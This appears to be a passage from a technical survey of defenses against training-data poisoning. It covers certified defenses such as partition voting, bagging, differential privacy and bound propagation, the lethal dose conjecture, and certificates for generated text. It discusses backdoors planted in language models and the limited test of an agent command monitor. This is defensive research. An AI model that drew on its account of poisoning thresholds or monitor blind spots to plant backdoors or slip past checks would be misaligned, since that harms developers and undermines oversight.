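Some defenses don't depend on the amount of poison. Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's commands before they run. Pallakonda and colleagues built such a monitor, in which a small classifier screens each command and a language model reviews the most suspicious ones in context. It caught every malicious call in their test and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate ones. However, all 3,181 malicious calls contained the same command, so the test shows that the monitor recognizes that command in many conversations, but not whether it would catch others.

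## What do certified defenses guarantee?

The guarantees described so far mostly limit the error of an estimate or an average loss, usually under assumptions about the clean data. A certified defense guarantees something about a single prediction. For a training set D and an input x, the defender proves that

$$f(D',x)=f(D,x)$$

for every training set D′ that differs from D by at most k inserted or deleted examples. The largest k for which the proof works is the prediction's certified radius.

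The proof assumes nothing about the data distribution, and it works even if D is already poisoned. If an attacker has inserted 50 examples and the radius is 60, the clean dataset is one of the possible D′, so training on it would have given the same answer. The 2017 certificate for SVMs required clean data and limited only the average loss.

A certified prediction can still be wrong. For example, a classifier that labels every input "cat" has an unlimited radius. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy at k, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and whose radius is at least k.

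### Deep Partition Aggregation

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, introduced the best-known method for making such certificates:

1. Sort the training examples into S separate groups, called shards, using a hash function, a fixed rule that turns each example into a number.
2. Train one model on each shard, with a fixed random seed so that the same shard always produces the same model.
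3. For a new input, let every model vote and return the answer with the most votes, breaking ties by a fixed rule.

For images, Levine and Feizi chose the shard by adding up the pixel values and taking the remainder after dividing by S. An example's shard must depend on that example alone. If the defender assigned shards by position in a file, inserting one example at the top would move all the others into new shards and could change every model.

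With the hash, an inserted or deleted example changes one shard, and so at most one vote. Suppose the leading answer has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up has $n_2$. After k changes, the leader still has at least $n_1-k$ votes and the runner-up has at most $n_2+k$. The leader wins if $n_1-k>n_2+k$, which means that

$$n_1-n_2\ge 2k+1.$$

Suppose 250 models give 180 votes to one answer, 40 to another and 30 to other answers. The gap is 140, so k = 69. In the worst case, 69 changes leave the leader ahead 111 to 109, and a 70th produces a tie. Replacing an example counts as two changes, because the old and new versions may fall in different shards. The prediction is therefore safe against 34 replaced examples.

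A defense needs a gap of 501 votes to withstand 250 inserted documents, the number that planted the gibberish backdoor. That requires 501 models if they all agree, and about 895 if the votes split in the same proportions as in the example. The largest training set in those experiments had 260 billion tokens, so each of 501 models would get about 520 million. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 26 million parameters, 1/500 the size of the model the researchers trained on the full set.

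### What the votes cost in accuracy

The table shows Levine and Feizi's results on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and traffic signs. The last column gives the number of insertions or deletions at which certified accuracy is 50%.

| Dataset | Shards | Images per shard | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Median certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
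| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 784 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |

More shards allow a larger gap, but each model then learns from less data and the models agree less often. On MNIST, where a model can learn something useful from 20 images, adding shards is worthwhile, and the radius reaches 0.85% of the training set. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 shards to 250 lowers both the accuracy and the radius. The best radius, 9, is far below the 500 poisons of a typical clean-label attack on this dataset, and below the 40 or so that made the gradient matching attack succeed. The certified defense is also about 25 points less accurate than ordinary networks trained on all of CIFAR-10, which reach about 95%.

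The loss of accuracy is larger on harder tasks. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, used a reduced-resolution version of ImageNet with 1.28 million pictures in 1,000 classes. A single network had 52.5% accuracy. Splitting the training data into three shards reduced accuracy to 35.9%, and 16 shards reduced it to 18.3%. Yet with three models, the defense can certify a prediction against at most one change to the training data, and with 16 models, at most seven.

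Computing time was less of a problem. Wang and Feizi divided the width of each network by the square root of the number of shards, because a smaller dataset needs a smaller network. Training with 16 shards took 2.9 hours in total, compared with 5.3 hours for one network. Classifying the 50,000 test pictures took longer, 119 seconds instead of 15.

Certificates can be much larger if the attacker can change only labels, because all the models can then share features learned from all the pictures without their labels, and each shard only has to supply enough labels for a final linear layer. With 1,000 shards, this version of the method classified 89.0% of CIFAR-10 correctly and had a median radius of 392 changed labels. A version specialized for telling ones from sevens certified 95.5% accuracy against 5,952 changed labels out of 13,007, or 46%, which is close to the 50% at which a majority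 stops being informative.

### Protection beyond the certificate

The vote count gives only a lower bound on the true radius, because the proof assumes that a single poisoned example can flip the vote of the model trained on it. Exact certification methods try to compute the true radius. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) aims to do this for attacks on labels.

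Wang and Feizi measured how loose their certificates are by attacking their ensembles with many more poisoned pictures than the certificates cover. They put a black square on random training pictures and changed the labels to one class. With a square 16 pixels wide and 32 poisoned pictures, the attack succeeded 70% of the time on a single network and 23% on a 16-shard ensemble. With 384 poisoned pictures, both rates were above 97%. With a one-pixel trigger and 1,281 poisoned pictures, the attack succeeded 67% of the time on the single network and 0.35% on the ensemble.

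They attribute the protection to the number of poisoned examples each model trains on. Splitting the data into 16 shards divides that number by 16 but leaves the share of poison in each shard about the same, and these attacks weaken as the training set shrinks, even when the share stays constant. The backdoors in language models likewise depended more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share.

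For an input that contains a trigger, the certificate guarantees only that the ensemble gives the same answer it would have given to that input, trigger included, without the poison. If the trigger also fools clean models, as a tennis ball can, the guaranteed answer is wrong.

### Overlapping and random subsets

Later methods get more protection from the same data. In Finite Aggregation, the defender trains more models on overlapping sets of examples, arranged in a fixed pattern. A poisoned example can then affect several models, but the attacker cannot choose each one individually, and some may not have voted for the leading class anyway. Wang and Feizi describe its bounds as better than those of separate shards. Run-off election also improves the bounds by adding a second stage of voting, without changing how the models are trained.

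Bagging trains each model on a random sample of the data. Suppose an attacker has changed r of N examples and each model trains on m random draws. The chance that a model sees any changed example is

$$q=1-\left(1-\frac rN\right)^m.$$

The leader's vote share can fall by at most q and the runner-up's can rise by at most q, so the prediction is safe if the leader is ahead by more than 2q. With 10 changes among 50,000 examples and 1,000 draws per model, q is 18%, so the leader must be ahead by more than 36 percentage points. Ten insertions into 50 separate shards of 1,000 could change at most 20% of the votes, so the protection is similar. But bagging's certificates are probabilistic, because the defender must estimate the vote shares from a limited number of models. Levine and Feizi also report that bagging's median radii on MNIST and CIFAR-10 were smaller than those of their own method.

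### The lethal dose conjecture

These results raise the question of how large any certificate could be. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) proposes an answer. Suppose that even the most data-efficient learner needs n clean examples to get a particular input right with reasonable probability. The conjecture is that, with N training examples, no defense can withstand more than a constant multiple of N/n poisons on that input. The attacker knows the distribution of the clean data and can both insert and remove examples. The attack succeeds when the learner does no better than a random guess.

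In a simple case, there are m possible inputs with unrelated labels, so a learner can only memorize them. It needs about m examples before it is likely to have seen a given input. In a dataset of N examples, that input appears about N/m times, and an attacker who replaces those examples controls the learner's answer for it. The attacker therefore needs to replace about 1/m of the dataset, a share inversely proportional to the number of clean examples the learner needs.

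Wang and colleagues proved the same relation for a much easier problem, in which the inputs already fall into k clean clusters and the learner only has to learn which label belongs to which cluster. The learner needs about k examples, and poisoning about 1/k of the data defeats it. Their third case has k classes, each normally distributed with the same spread in every direction.

They also gave a more general argument about two data distributions, U and V, that have different right answers for the same input. If Δ is the total variation distance between U and V, each example distinguishes them with probability at most Δ, so a learner needs at least about 1/Δ examples to tell them apart. An attacker can turn a sample from U into one from V by changing about ΔN of its N examples. If n is about 1/Δ, the lethal number is about N/n.

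However, n can be much larger than 1/Δ, and for close decisions classical robust estimation can then do better than the conjecture allows. Suppose two equally common classes lie on a line, each with a standard deviation of 1, and an input between their centers is 0.01 closer to one than to the other. A classifier that estimates each center by the class mean needs about 40,000 examples to pick the nearer center 84% of the time. Under the conjecture, the lethal share is then about 0.0025%. But if the classifier uses class medians and a very large dataset, an attacker has to change about 0.2% of the data to reverse the answer, which is 80 times as much. This ratio grows as the two distances become more equal, so adding a constant factor to the conjecture can't account for it. The proof for normal classes has the same weakness, since it gives only a minimum for n.

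Where the conjecture does hold, partitioning is close to the best possible defense. The defender makes N/n shards of n examples each, so that most models are right. If the right answer leads the runner-up by a share g of the votes, the certified radius is about

$$\frac g2\cdot\frac Nn,$$

which is within a constant factor of the limit. With 50,000 examples, shards of 1,000 and a lead of 50 points, it is about 12.

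A defender should therefore look for models that learn from less data. Wang and colleagues tried this by training on images altered with stronger random transformations. On CIFAR-10, the models then needed half as much data for the same accuracy, so the defender could double the number of shards. The certified attack size roughly doubled at similar accuracy, and on traffic signs it more than tripled. When they used a nearest-neighbor rule as the base model, partitioning also gave about the same protection as a similar nearest-neighbor defense, which had seemed much stronger when high accuracy wasn't required.

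If the amount of clean data a model needs for a task (n) stays fixed, the number of poisons a defense could tolerate grows in proportion to the dataset (N). Ordinary training gets no such benefit, at least against the backdoor that 250 documents planted at every size tested. Suppose a billion tokens of clean text were enough for a model to answer a question. A corpus of 260 billion tokens could then be split into 260 shards, enough to certify the answer against up to 129 inserted documents. A corpus of 10 trillion tokens could be split into 10,000 shards, enough for up to 4,999. In practice, developers train on larger datasets because the tasks they care about need more data, so n may grow almost as fast as N. On the ImageNet task, even splitting the data three ways lowered accuracy by 17 points.

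### Certificates from differential privacy

Researchers designed differential privacy to stop a model from revealing whether a particular person's record was in its training data. Because this means that no single record can change the result much, it also limits poisoning. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, give the standard definition. A randomized training method M is (a, δ)-private if, for any two datasets A and B that differ in one example and any set O of possible outcomes,

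$$P(M(A)\in O)\le e^{a}\,P(M(B)\in O)+\delta.$$

(Most papers write ε for a.) Moving from one dataset to another through k single changes, and applying the inequality each time, gives a bound for a group of k examples:

$$P(M(A)\in O)\le e^{ka}\,P(M(B)\in O)+\delta\,\frac{e^{ka}-1}{e^{a}-1}.$$

To get a certificate, the defender trains many models with fresh randomness and returns the most common answer. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the probabilities of the two leading answers, and take δ = 0 for simplicity. After k changes, the first is at least $e^{-ka}p_1$ and the second at most $e^{ka}p_2$, so the answer stays the same if

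$$k<\frac{\ln(p_1/p_2)}{2a}.$$

With $p_1$ = 90% and $p_2$ = 5%, a privacy parameter of a = 0.1 certifies 14 changes and a = 1 certifies one. Certifying 250 would take a parameter below 0.006, which requires a lot of noise. Private training usually uses the clipping and noise described earlier, which lowered accuracy considerably even when the researchers weren't seeking a certificate.

The group bound is also looser than necessary. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) replaces it with a numerical calculation for each combination of added and removed examples that makes up k changes. For clipping with noise, the certificate is the best possible for any analysis that treats what happens after the noise as a black box. The paper also points out that a 2023 analysis by Liu and colleagues mistakenly left out the fact that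 several poisons in the same batch can push the model several times as far as one. The certificates still weaken with every pass through the data, and the defender has to train many models to estimate the probabilities.

One advantage of the privacy approach is that it can combine guarantees from different kinds of randomness. If the defender picks one of S partition models at random, R changes to the training data can affect the chosen model with probability at most R/S. Adding noise to the test picture gives a separate guarantee against small changes to that picture. The paper combines the two guarantees into a certificate against a poisoner who also uses a faint trigger.

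Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, give similar certificates for bagging with noise. They set separate limits on the number of corrupted examples, the change to each one's features and label, and the change to the test input. These limits suit clean-label attacks, which alter each picture only slightly, because a certificate that allows arbitrary replacements covers much more than such an attacker can do.

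### Following every possible training run

Votes and privacy both require the defender to change how training works. Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, instead certify an ordinary training run. Alongside the model, they keep a lower and an upper limit for every parameter, which together contain every value that the attacker could have caused. For each batch:

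1. Find the range of gradients that each example could have, given any parameters within the current limits.
2. For each parameter separately, let the attacker corrupt the n examples that would push it furthest up, and then the n that would push it furthest down.
3. Average the results to get limits $\Delta_L$ and $\Delta_U$ on the gradient step.
4. With step size α, lower the bottom limit to $\theta_L-\alpha\Delta_U$ and move the top limit to $\theta_U-\alpha\Delta_L$.

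After training, a prediction is certified if every set of parameters within the limits gives the same answer. If the attacker can insert arbitrary examples, the developer must also clip the gradients, because otherwise a single poisoned example could widen the limits by any amount.

The method is sound, but its bounds can be very loose. Suppose a model fits a single constant θ with loss (y−θ)²/2, so the average gradient is θ minus the mean response. In real training with learning rate α, each step multiplies the distance between any two values of θ by 1−α. But the method pairs the lowest θ with the gradient at the highest θ, and vice versa, so each step multiplies the distance between its limits by 1+α. With α = 0.1, that distance grows almost 14,000-fold in 100 steps, even if the attacker does nothing after the first step.

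For this reason, useful guarantees often require large batches or few passes through the data. Sosnin and colleagues also tried solving for the limits exactly. On a model with ten parameters and 128 training examples, one of which could have a flipped label, this reduced the total width of the limits from 340 to 15 but took 54 minutes instead of 2 seconds.

So far the method works on small networks or on the last layers of larger ones. On MNIST, with each picture reduced to 32 features and an attacker who could only flip labels, it computed certificates in seconds. A partition ensemble of 3,000 models took about 20 hours but certified more predictions in every test. On a set of retina scans, where only the last layer was fine-tuned, the guaranteed accuracy stayed above that of the original model until about 600 of the 3,000 suspect scans in each batch had wrong labels. Sosnin and colleagues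 also fine-tuned only the final layers of the largest network they tested, which predicts steering angles from road images.

### Certificates for generated text

A language model generates tokens one at a time from a vocabulary of tens of thousands, and each token affects the later ones. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) distinguishes two guarantees. Stability means that no attacker within the budget can change the text. Validity means that no such attacker can make the model produce a particular harmful text. An attack that changes the first word of an answer from "You" to "To" violates stability, but the new answer may be harmless.

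The gap between the top two answers is enough to certify stability. To certify validity, Ghitu and Wicker introduced Targeted Partition Aggregation, which counts the fewest votes an attacker must move to put a chosen token in first place. The attacker does this by always taking votes from whichever token is leading. Suppose 20 models give 10 votes to one token, 9 to a second and 1 to a harmful third. Moving one vote from the first to the second changes the output, so the stability radius is 0. To make the harmful token win, the attacker must move seven votes, which leaves the count at 6, 6 and 8, because six moves produce at best a tie.

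The ensemble generates longer text by voting on one token, adding the winner to the text and voting again. The guarantee for a passage is the smallest radius among its tokens. Waiting for every model at every token is slow, so the models can also vote on whole phrases. But different models may word the same content differently, which splits the votes.

In the largest test, Ghitu and Wicker fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model to choose among 150 software tools. They split 50,000 examples into 500 shards of 100 and counted any other valid tool call as harmful. The median radius was 249, or 0.5% of the data, close to the maximum for 500 models. The ensemble picked the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning, so many of the protected calls may have been wrong.

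The ensemble took 150 seconds to answer one request on a single graphics processor, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model. Running all the models in parallel would remove the delay but require much more hardware. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made the ensemble six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median radius to 163.

A second test used 20 shards of a dataset of human preferences between answers, with three models of 1 to 4 billion parameters. The table shows the share of prompts whose first token had a certificate. Each range covers the three models.

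| Guarantee for the first token | 1 change | 5 changes | 9 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability, ordinary vote | 86–95% | 45–70% | 10–46% |
| Stability, run-off election | 100% | 91–96% | 42–62% |
| Validity | 100% | 96–99% | 26–55% |
| Validity, one budget for 100 prompts | 100% | 100% | 93–99% |

Twenty models can certify robustness to at most nine changes. The last row is higher because the attacker must spread the same poisons over many prompts, so it doesn't apply to someone who cares about only one prompt. Guarantees for longer passages were weaker. With the ordinary vote, the guaranteed opening of an answer averaged about six tokens for one change and at most half a token for nine.

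Ghitu and Wicker also ran a real attack that poisoned 10% of the preference data, far more than any of these certificates cover. Its three highest success rates against a single model were 40.5%, 47.0% and 48.9%, and the ensemble cut them to 2.9%, 1.9% and 5.7%. Each of the ensemble's 20 models still trained on data that were about 10% poisoned, but with only a twentieth as many poisoned examples.

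The certificates cover only the data that the defender splits, here the fine-tuning data. All the models in an ensemble start from the same pretrained model. If an attacker had planted a backdoor in that pretrained model, like the backdoor in the command-line agents that survived three stages of clean training, it could be present in all 500 models, and the vote would not protect against it.
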